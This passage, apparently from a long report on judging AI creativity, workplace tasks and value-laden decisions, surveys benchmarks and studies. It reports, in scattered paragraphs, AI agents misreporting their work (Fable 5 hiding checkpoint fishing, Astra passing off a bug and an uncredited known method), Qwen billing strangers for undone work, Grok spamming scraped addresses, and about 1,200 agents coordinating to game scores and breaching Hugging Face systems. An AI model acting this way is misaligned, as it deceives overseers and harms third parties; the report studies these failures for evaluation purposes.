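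General readers also disagreed among themselves about quality. In the first round, two of them would pick the same passage only about 54% of the time, a kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two trained readers would agree about 70% of the time, a kappa of 0.41. With enough readers, a 57% preference can be statistically significant even though two readers agree only slightly more often than chance.

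Hiding the authors' names doesn't guarantee that a comparison is blind. Detection software recognised 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the more machine-like the software found a passage, the less trained readers liked it. Readers may have disliked the clichés, or guessed that AI wrote the passages and marked them down for that. Testers could separate the two explanations by asking readers to guess the author of each passage after rating it.

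The study's design limits what the fine-tuned models' success shows about general intelligence. There were 30 models, one for each of 30 authors, so no single system achieved the results in the last two columns. The task rewarded resemblance to an existing writer, which is nearly the opposite of novelty. A 450-word passage also can't show whether the writer could sustain a plot, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI could write a Pulitzer-calibre book.

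### AI judges and peer review

Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI judges match human ratings on requests with many good answers. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each answer or pair of answers. AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. They are therefore less reliable for works people disagree about, which may include the most original ones.

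Anthropic tried to avoid this problem when it built TASTE, a test of judgement about research proposals in AI safety. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers agreed. Even on these, Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the official answer 77% of the time. A model that scored 77% would therefore match a human researcher, and one that scored 95% would have learned to match this panel's preferences more closely than other researchers do. Neither score would show that the preferred proposals lead to better research.

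AI reviewers of finished papers can also disagree. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents send their drafts to several AI reviewers. One, built at Stanford, recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised harshly. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, another 2026 test of research agents, warns that the Stanford reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft. The human experts agreed with that verdict, but a tool that rejects every paper would have reached it too. Testers have to include some good papers to find out whether an AI reviewer can recognise good work.

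Human peer review is also a noisy measure. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. This matters for one of the best-known claims about AI research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist, which had three papers under review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. One passed the first round of review. If each paper had the average submission's chance, at least one would pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

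### Carrying the ideas out

Testers can better judge an idea's value by trying it. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang found that experts rated an AI's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned 43 of the AI and human ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper on it. New reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of ten.

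| Criterion | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead over the human ideas in the second scoring. The human ideas then scored higher, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every criterion. For most criteria, an idea's first score barely predicted its second.

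The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because the researchers weren't allowed to change the core of an idea, and carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. Perhaps reviewers can imagine something original when they read a vague proposal, while a finished paper shows them exactly what was done. If so, the novelty ratings of proposals partly measure how well they are written.

The ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now two years old, so newer models' ideas might keep their lead. The method is also expensive to repeat, since carrying out 43 ideas cost about $114,000 in pay at the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. The outcome also depends on who carries out each idea, so a good idea can fail because it was carried out badly. Random assignment evens this out across many ideas, but it doesn't make the result for any single idea reliable.

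### One good answer or a hundred similar ones

All the methods so far judge works one at a time or in pairs, so they can't detect a system that keeps producing the same good idea. Jiang and colleagues looked for this by asking more than 70 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings matched, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar. Two models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

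Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence with newer models and found the original comparison too easy, because it set answers to the same request against answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% of the pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Much of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study asked people to answer the same requests, so we can't tell from them whether people's answers would be more varied.

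Counting ideas directly is more informative than measuring similarity. If pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i, the effective number of ideas is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number of metaphors, N, is 4 if four metaphors are equally common, but 1.8 if one of them accounts for 85% of the answers and the others for 5% each. Schaeffer and colleagues found an N of 1.86 among the answers that committed to a single metaphor for time, which was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

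Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) do compare models with humans in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers, identified the earlier work each had built on, and asked nine models to propose a new idea from the same earlier work. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted every idea, including its own, by the kind of gap it addressed, such as a missing explanation or an untested assumption. The models proposed connecting separate lines of work in 47–64% of cases, compared with 12% for the humans. The effective number described above was 6.1 equally common kinds for the human ideas, out of a possible seven, and 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas.

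Judged individually, Claude's ideas looked as good as the human ones. The model that sorted the ideas also rated how precisely each one identified a problem, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude's ideas averaged 2.60 and those in the published papers averaged 2.56. A test that compared only one idea with another could therefore have shown a tie and missed the difference in variety.

However, Chen and colleagues compared each model with thousands of research teams, and one professor given 11,683 attempts would also repeat favourite approaches. The comparison is a fair test of whether one system could replace a research community, but not of whether it is as creative as a single researcher. The repetition may also be easier to reduce than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A harness that asked for different answers could therefore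 give an AI system more variety than its model shows by default.

### Three tests of invention in research

Three recent tests of AI research seem to contradict one another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that an AI chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that two models fell far short of a recent human invention. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, experts rejected both papers that agents had produced.

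TasteVal has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a model. The AI or human being tested describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries it out and reports a score. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one powerful graphics chip. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at a task is the baseline. To compare a model with that baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and calculate

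computing time the expert needed to reach it / computing time the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Results often differed greatly between tasks, so the factor on any particular problem could be far from 2.3.

Owen and Bye, of Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training a model. They compared the results with SDPO, a published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol knew. Fable 5 achieved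 no real improvement. It repeated almost identical runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and barely mentioned this in its write-up.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 for using the model. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

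| Test | What the AI was given | What it had to supply | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem, data and a score after each experiment | A series of experiments | Score on hidden data |
| Owen and Bye | A goal and a strong existing method | A new technique | Gain compared with a human invention |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Hypotheses, data, a standard of evidence and a paper | Verdict of the original authors |

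The tests covered different sets of models, but that doesn't explain the contrast, because Opus 4.8, whose papers the experts rejected, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, about level with the best human attempts. The contrast more likely comes from how much the tasks left open. On TasteVal, a researcher who gives up too early on a good idea can see the score stall and go back. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score. They began with hypotheses much like the original authors', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their money unspent.

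Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without them. The obvious next experiment is to hide the scores from people too.

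Each of the two less favourable tests may also be too harsh on AI. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and Owen and Bye didn't count the ideas that other researchers tried and abandoned. A typical human expert given 3,000 hours of computing time might also fail to match SDPO. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions, and two papers are a very small sample. But the faults were serious, and a second system with a different model and harness repeated most of them on one of the questions.

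TasteVal's favourable result is not evidence of deep originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access compare 540 of the AI submissions with the existing literature. Most tuned a known recipe or combined several, some changed a part, and none introduced a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, but with only about 24 human runs, that proves little. If experts invented something in 5% of runs, 24 runs would still contain no invention 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). Still, the test can't support the claim that people invent new components while AI only adjusts existing ones.

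Epoch's test also shows how easily a tester can mistake memory for invention. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that paper's method. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, although Astra had searched for the name in the code it was given. A tester who didn't know the paper might have credited Astra with the idea.

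None of the three tests requires an AI to decide what is worth studying. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that did this and produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but low on novelty. Nobody has checked those ratings against human decisions, so they are weak evidence either way.

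### Why proofs are easier to judge

Mathematicians can judge creative work with much less disagreement, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a form a computer can read, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether the proof came from a person, a model or 10,000 agents, or whether anybody finds it elegant. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

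A solution to a famous open problem would also largely meet Boden's other requirements. Mathematicians have already said they want the answer, specialists would know if anyone had published it, and they often have expectations on record that the result could upset. Computer scientists had built many results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that no method can solve a certain basic logic problem much faster than brute force. In October an OpenAI system refuted it with a proof checked in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic posted a separate refutation by a Claude model. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list both results among what AI produced this year, alongside the Navier–Stokes proof and a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers.

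These are creative achievements by any reasonable standard, and they refute the claim that AI can only recombine what it has read. They are evidence of creativity in solving problems that people have posed. Genewein and colleagues also mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many checked in Lean. Lean can confirm that those theorems are true, but it can't pick out the ones worth reading.

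Some engineering results are easy to check. Anyone can count the steps in a faster method for multiplying matrices, or measure the area of a smaller circuit. Most creative work can't be checked this easily. A program has no rules for judging a novel, and testing a theory in biology may take years of experiments.

### Creative claims that testers can settle now

The following claims are narrow enough to test with methods that already exist. Each leaves a larger claim open.

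| Claim | A suitable test | What a success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers prefer this system's short stories to those of published writers | Blind pairs, with readers guessing the author after they rate; separate results for general readers | Whether it can write a good novel, or a new kind of story |
| Its research ideas work better than experts' ideas | Random assignment of both to people who carry them out | Whether it can choose important questions |
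| It can invent methods as good as recent human ones | Many published methods from after the model's training, with experts attempting the same tasks | Whether anything it invents is new to the world |
| Its ideas are as varied as those of 100 people | One answer from each of 100 people and 100 fresh runs, with judges counting distinct ideas | Whether any of the ideas are good |
| It can solve open mathematical problems | A list of problems published in advance, with computer-checked proofs | Whether it can pose problems that others want solved |

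A claim of general creativity would need one fixed system to pass several of these tests.

Claims about lasting value take longer to test. A developer could mix 100 of its system's research ideas with 100 from experts, publish them all without saying which are which, and count ten years later how many from each group had proved useful. The result would be hard to dispute, but it would apply to a system that nobody had used for years.

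## Judging work that depends on its context

It can take ten years to find out whether a research idea is good. Clients and managers can judge most office work much sooner, but they rely on knowledge that isn't in the work itself, such as what the client really wanted, how the company usually does things and who had to approve the result. Benchmark designers tend to write this knowledge into the instructions or leave it out of the scoring. Either way, a high score may be weak evidence of how well a system would do in a real workplace.

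### What a complete brief removes

Some standards are so familiar to professionals that nobody states them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a client named Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose the break around the end of August 2027, because she must have lived in the condo for two of the five years before the sale. Anna hadn't asked about a deadline, but a good accountant would have warned her, because sales get delayed. If a January sale slipped by seven months, the omission could cost her $37,500 at a 15% tax rate, and nobody would notice it before then.

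Other tasks are hard because of the organisation around them. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a human resources employee who has to determine the official service dates of staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some conflict or are confidential. The paper calls this *organisational difficulty*. *Technical difficulty* is what remains when the worker has the information, the goal and the authority to act. For example, solving a complex engineering problem from a full specification is technically hard but organisationally easy.

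They identify six conditions that can make work organisationally difficult. The table applies these to the merger, with some invented details.

| Condition | In the merger task | In a complete brief |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on other tasks | Payroll needs the dates and may send back queries | The dates are the only output |
| Scattered information | The handbook and the agreement disagree | One consistent set of documents |
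| Authority | The benefits administrator must approve exceptions | Permission for every step |
| Timing | The consultant takes two days to reply | Everything available from the start |
| Conflicting interests | Staff want early dates; finance wants late ones | Nobody with a stake in the answer |
| Change | Lawyers amend the agreement halfway through | Facts that stay fixed |

Test designers have a good reason to complete the brief, since faulty instructions could otherwise cause a system to fail. Sun and colleagues accept a task for Agents' Last Exam only when it has a description, input files, named software, an expected deliverable and a scoring method, and their reviewers also check that the context is sufficient. But if an expert spends two days finding out what a client needs and writes it into the brief, the expert has done part of the job before the system starts.

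Barres and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks to find out how many include organisational conditions, and support each finding with a quotation. Only 118 benchmarks (23%) were described as including any of the six conditions in their tasks or scoring, and about half of those included just one. The share rose from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026. Even the benchmarks that include some of the conditions usually represent authority as a written policy, and almost none include work with colleagues. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which produces benchmarks and stands to gain if customers want new kinds. The quotations make false positives unlikely, but if Claude overlooked some passages, the true figures are higher.

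### Comparisons with a professional's finished work

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work. The experts who judged its results didn't know which ones came from a person. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), they used detailed rubrics and found the best models close to parity with professionals when the benchmark launched in September 2025. GPT-5.2 later reached parity, though Epoch AI noted that AI's wider economic effects were still muted.

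Scores have since risen on the public tasks, but Mercor has also run models on an extended version with tasks that developers haven't seen.

| Model | Original tasks | Mercor's version | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

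Developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five models on the public tasks and the highest on Mercor's. Neither version tests much context, because graders who work from the same request as the system have no more information about the client than it does.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a real transaction. It contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web apps. The Decoder puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

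When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the increase may not be due to the models alone. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and roughly 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

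A second freelancer of equal skill who did every project would score only 50% if the evaluators never declared a tie. Ties would raise that score, but nobody would expect it to reach 100%. Fable 5.2's 41.3% therefore doesn't mean it is less than halfway to human level. Measuring how far it is from matching second freelancers would require scoring them on the index too.

The low scores of 2025 also had little to do with context. Tech Brew (2025) reported that agents handed in corrupt or empty files and skipped parts of the instructions, and knowing more about the client would not have fixed that. Bing Liu of Scale AI, which helped develop the index, told Tech Brew that agents also struggled with ambiguous requirements. This is closer to a problem of context, and a freelancer can often solve it by asking the client.

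### Work judged by the people who would use it

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work and graded the results itself. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

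*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, but that every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and worst where they had to use judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the models' output length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a cluttered chart.

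The models that fell short in Hong's November test included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models in Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's test, like other deliberately difficult tests, understates how much of the work AI can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept the task and the leaders had scored 100% on it, the leaders' average would have been about 68%, with all tasks counted equally. Editors also send back people's first drafts, so the results would be easier to interpret if we could compare them with scores for new employees' first attempts.

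Automatic tests of code have a similar problem. METR has found that AI-written code can pass them even when a project's maintainers wouldn't merge it into the shared codebase. The tests check what the code does in certain cases, but maintainers also care whether other people can understand it, whether it duplicates an existing function, and whether it will make later changes harder. For example, if an agent's code passes the tests 80% of the time and maintainers would accept 60% of the code that passes, a benchmark based only on the tests would give the agent a score of 80%, even though it produces usable code only 48% of the time.

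### Agents in charge of businesses

Running a business involves nearly everything that a complete brief leaves out, and profit looks like an objective score. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. In the trial, which began on 30 November, three models started five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, a website, a browser and email. The agents had no human help and could not approach strangers to make sales. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give easy refunds and sell something customers couldn't simply get from a chatbot.

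All 15 businesses lost money. The table summarises the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all three models. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, which is arguably better evidence of business ability, but it spent more on them than they brought in. The trial lasted just over three days, and many successful human businesses also lose money that early. No human founders worked under the same rules for comparison, so the losses show only that these agents didn't make a quick profit.

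Judging agents by profit can also reward the wrong behaviour. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but if a few recipients had paid first, Qwen would have led a ranking by revenue. Barres and colleagues would score conduct separately from the result, so good work couldn't make up for ignoring confidentiality or a required approval.

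In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent took over an existing phone app for 24 hours. It made several sound changes to the code, which is the part of the job that a software benchmark would have tested, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

In a longer trial, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge of human staff at a Stockholm café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Its daily ordering was much worse. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and sometimes ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.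 In about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup.

### Missing intelligence or missing access?

Defenders of AGI can reply that a brilliant new employee would also fail many of these tests if they had to work from a short brief and couldn't phone anybody. On this view, the systems lack access to information rather than intelligence. A critic will answer that a capable newcomer notices what is missing and goes to find it. To decide between them, we need to know whether a system lacked a fact, could have found it but didn't, or had it and misused it.

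In several cases the system had the information it needed. The agent that advised Anna had correctly applied the residence rule to both sale dates, so it could have worked out when she would stop qualifying. Astra could see that its setting had cut the runs short, and Fable 5.1 had plenty of well-designed charts to imitate. A new employee with the same information might make the same mistakes, but we couldn't blame those mistakes on missing information.

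Other tests make the information available but hard to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks. The material is scattered across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. This scoring is harsh. If a task had 20 criteria and a system met each one 84% of the time, independently, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). But occasional slips can't explain why no model met even half of the criteria on 31 tasks.

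The café is a harder case. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's strange orders on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account. If she is right, having the harness show the model a stock list before each order should stop most of the repeat purchases. The fault would then lie in the harness, but anyone who claims that the whole AI system is generally intelligent would still have to count it as the system's failure. The loss of old orders doesn't explain the canned tomatoes, unless the menu had dropped out of the window too.

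Agents do not always struggle to coordinate. Barres and colleagues mention an incident in July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to organise an attempt to game their scores. This led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But these agents were working with one another towards a shared aim, whereas a human workplace also requires dealing with people who have different information and interests, and who may take days to reply.

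How much these failures matter to a claim of AGI depends on how the claim defines AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick points out that this definition excludes work with other people and most actual jobs. A failure to run a café therefore counts against the claim that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but not against Mollick's claim.

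### A fair comparison with a new employee

A fair test would put the system and qualified newcomers in the same position. The organisers would take completed projects from a real company and recruit people who had never worked there. Both sides would get the same documents, software, permissions and deadline, say five working days. They could send written questions to the same colleagues, who wouldn't know whether a person or a machine was asking and would answer from the same fact sheets. Using AI to play the colleagues would be cheaper, but Barres and colleagues say it is still an open question whether simulated people are valid stand-ins for real ones.

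The company's managers would then judge the work without knowing who did it. They would separately record any confidential facts disclosed, approvals skipped and hours of colleagues' time used. The hours matter because an agent could get one date right by sending colleagues 300 questions, which would only shift the work to them.

Each project needs two versions, one with a complete brief and one where the worker has to find the context. Nobody should do both versions of the same project, because they would remember the answers. Existing employees can serve as a third group, to show how much familiarity with the company helps. The following figures, for the share of projects that managers accept, are invented.

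| Group | Complete brief | Context to be found | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 88% | 48% | 40 |
| New employees | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| Existing employees | 90% | 86% | 4 |

Let S₁ and S₂ be the system's scores with and without the complete brief, and H₁ and H₂ the new employees' scores. The system's extra loss is

C = (S₁ − S₂) − (H₁ − H₂)

which here is 40 − 15 = 25 points. The system does the technical work as well as the newcomers but is much worse at finding and using context. If the newcomers had also fallen to 45%, C would be zero, and the defender would be right that anyone without the company's knowledge would have failed. With 100 projects in each of the four cells, C would typically be off by about 8 points through chance, so a difference of 25 would be fairly convincing.

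Testers could then look for the cause by rerunning the failed projects and supplying one missing fact each time. A system that succeeds once it has the fact is weak at searching or asking for it, while one that still fails is weak in judgement.

The organisers could include late consequences by adding an event after both sides have handed in their work. They might announce that Anna's buyer has pulled out and see whose advice is still sound, or ask another programmer to extend the code six months later and time how long it takes. A business trial should last at least a year and include human founders with the same starting money and rules.

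The test should also continue long enough for newcomers to learn the job. If new employees lose 15 points in their first week and 5 in their third month, while the system loses 40 both times, the system isn't learning from experience at the company, even if it can store notes. This comparison would measure how well the system meets Brockman's criterion for AGI, which is that it can learn from its user and adapt to that user's needs.

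## Judging tasks whose right answer depends on values

A company's managers can usually agree on whether a tax memo is ready to send, but two experienced judges who know the same law and facts may recommend different sentences for a burglar, because the first cares more about deterring other burglars and the second cares more about this burglar's chance of reform. Sentencing advice is a *value-laden task*, meaning that its right answer depends partly on moral, legal or social values over which competent people differ. Other examples are allocating a scarce treatment, deciding whether a website should remove an insulting post, and counselling a widow who wonders whether she should have ended her husband's treatment sooner. People are paid to do all four, so anyone who claims that AI outperforms people at most valuable work has to say how to judge performance on these tasks.

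### Three things a test might measure

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave moral problems to people and models. In one, a doctor in a war zone has only enough medicine for one of two critically ill patients, a child and an elderly person. Testers could score an answer in three ways.

| Measure | What it records here | What it assumes about ethics |
|---|---|---|
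| Agreement with a population | How often other people would choose the same patient | Nothing, if the claim is about predicting opinion; that most people are right, if the claim is about judging well |
| Quality of reasons | Whether the answer weighs such things as the years of life at stake and who depends on each patient | That some considerations are relevant and others aren't, even where verdicts differ |
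| Correctness | Whether the answer names the right patient | That there is a right answer and the testers know it |

A system can score well on one of the three measures and badly on another. In a society that accepted slavery, a system could have agreed with nearly everybody and been wrong, while a dissenter with excellent reasons would have scored badly on agreement. Kilov and colleagues compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes. Correctness is the hardest of the three to score in contested cases, because the testers would first have to settle the moral question themselves.

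### Outperforming people by siding with the majority

Suppose that 70% of people would give the medicine to the child and 30% to the elderly person. A system that always answers "the child" agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time, since both choose the child 49% of the time (0.7²) and both choose the elderly person 9% of the time (0.3²). The system therefore scores 12 percentage points higher than people on this measure, as would a program that could only print "the child".

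If a share p of people hold the majority view, the system's lead is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

The lead depends only on how divided people are. It is zero when they are evenly split or unanimous, and it peaks at 12.5 points when 75% agree.

The sample claim about Astra, in which a majority of three graders decides each comparison, has this weakness. Suppose social workers, including the graders, split 70/30 over a kind of case, and the system always gives the majority's answer. Suppose also that graders pick at random when both answers are the same. The worker will give the minority's answer 30% of the time, and at least two graders will then side with the system 78.4% of the time. The system wins about 59% of all comparisons (0.3 × 0.784 + 0.7 × 0.5), which exceeds the 55% margin even if its work is no better than the worker's in any other way. Graders could avoid this by comparing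 only pieces of work that reach the same conclusion, but they would then be judging the reasons and not the decision.

Averages produce the same effect. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings, from 0 to 9, of how appropriate it is to do things such as cry on a bus or laugh at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were more accurate than the answers of any of the 555 people. Three later models did better than 96% to 98.7% of them.

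Strimling and colleagues asked the models to predict the average rating, but asked people for their own views. If five people rate something 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 6.2 and their answers miss it by 2.2 points on average, although nobody has made a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that people rating appropriateness are estimating a shared norm more than expressing a personal preference. Researchers could check this by asking people to predict the average too. GPT-4.5 also made some odd errors, such as giving reading in church 2.7 when people gave it 6.4.

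The choice of population can reverse a result. If 80% of people in one country and 30% in another of equal size choose option A, a system that always chooses A agrees with 55% of the combined population. Two people drawn at random from that population agree 50.5% of the time, so the system seems to predict opinion better than a typical person does. But two people from the same country agree 63% of the time on average, so the system is a worse guide to local opinion than a typical person from that country. All of Strimling and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, so their result provides little evidence about norms elsewhere.

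### What majority votes hide

Developers of moderation software often ask several annotators to label each post and treat the majority's label as correct. Suppose three of ten annotators belong to the group that a post insults. Those three call it abusive, the other seven don't, and the label becomes "acceptable". A system that has learned to predict such labels is scored as correct even though it disagrees with every annotator from the insulted group. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority labels discard information about how difficult each case is, and that models trained on them inherit a bias against minority views.

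Some disagreement is just carelessness, and asking the same people twice helps to separate the two. Score option A as +1 and option B as −1, and let μ (mu) be the average answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that two different people will disagree with probability

(1 − μ²)/2

With a 70/30 split, μ is 0.4 and the probability that two people disagree is 42%, which matches the 58% agreement above. If a person who answers twice gives different answers 10% of the time, the remaining 32 percentage points reflect lasting differences of opinion. If repeated answers differ 42% of the time, there are no lasting differences, and everyone is unsure. A system that always says A scores 70% in both situations, but it overrules a settled minority only in the first.

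Gordon and colleagues used this idea to build a correction called disagreement deconvolution. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes the method as comparing a system's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion instead of the majority's label. When Gordon and colleagues tried it on five tasks, the reported performance fell drastically on some of them. Part of such a fall is unavoidable, because when opinions are split 70/30, no single answer can match more than 70% of them.

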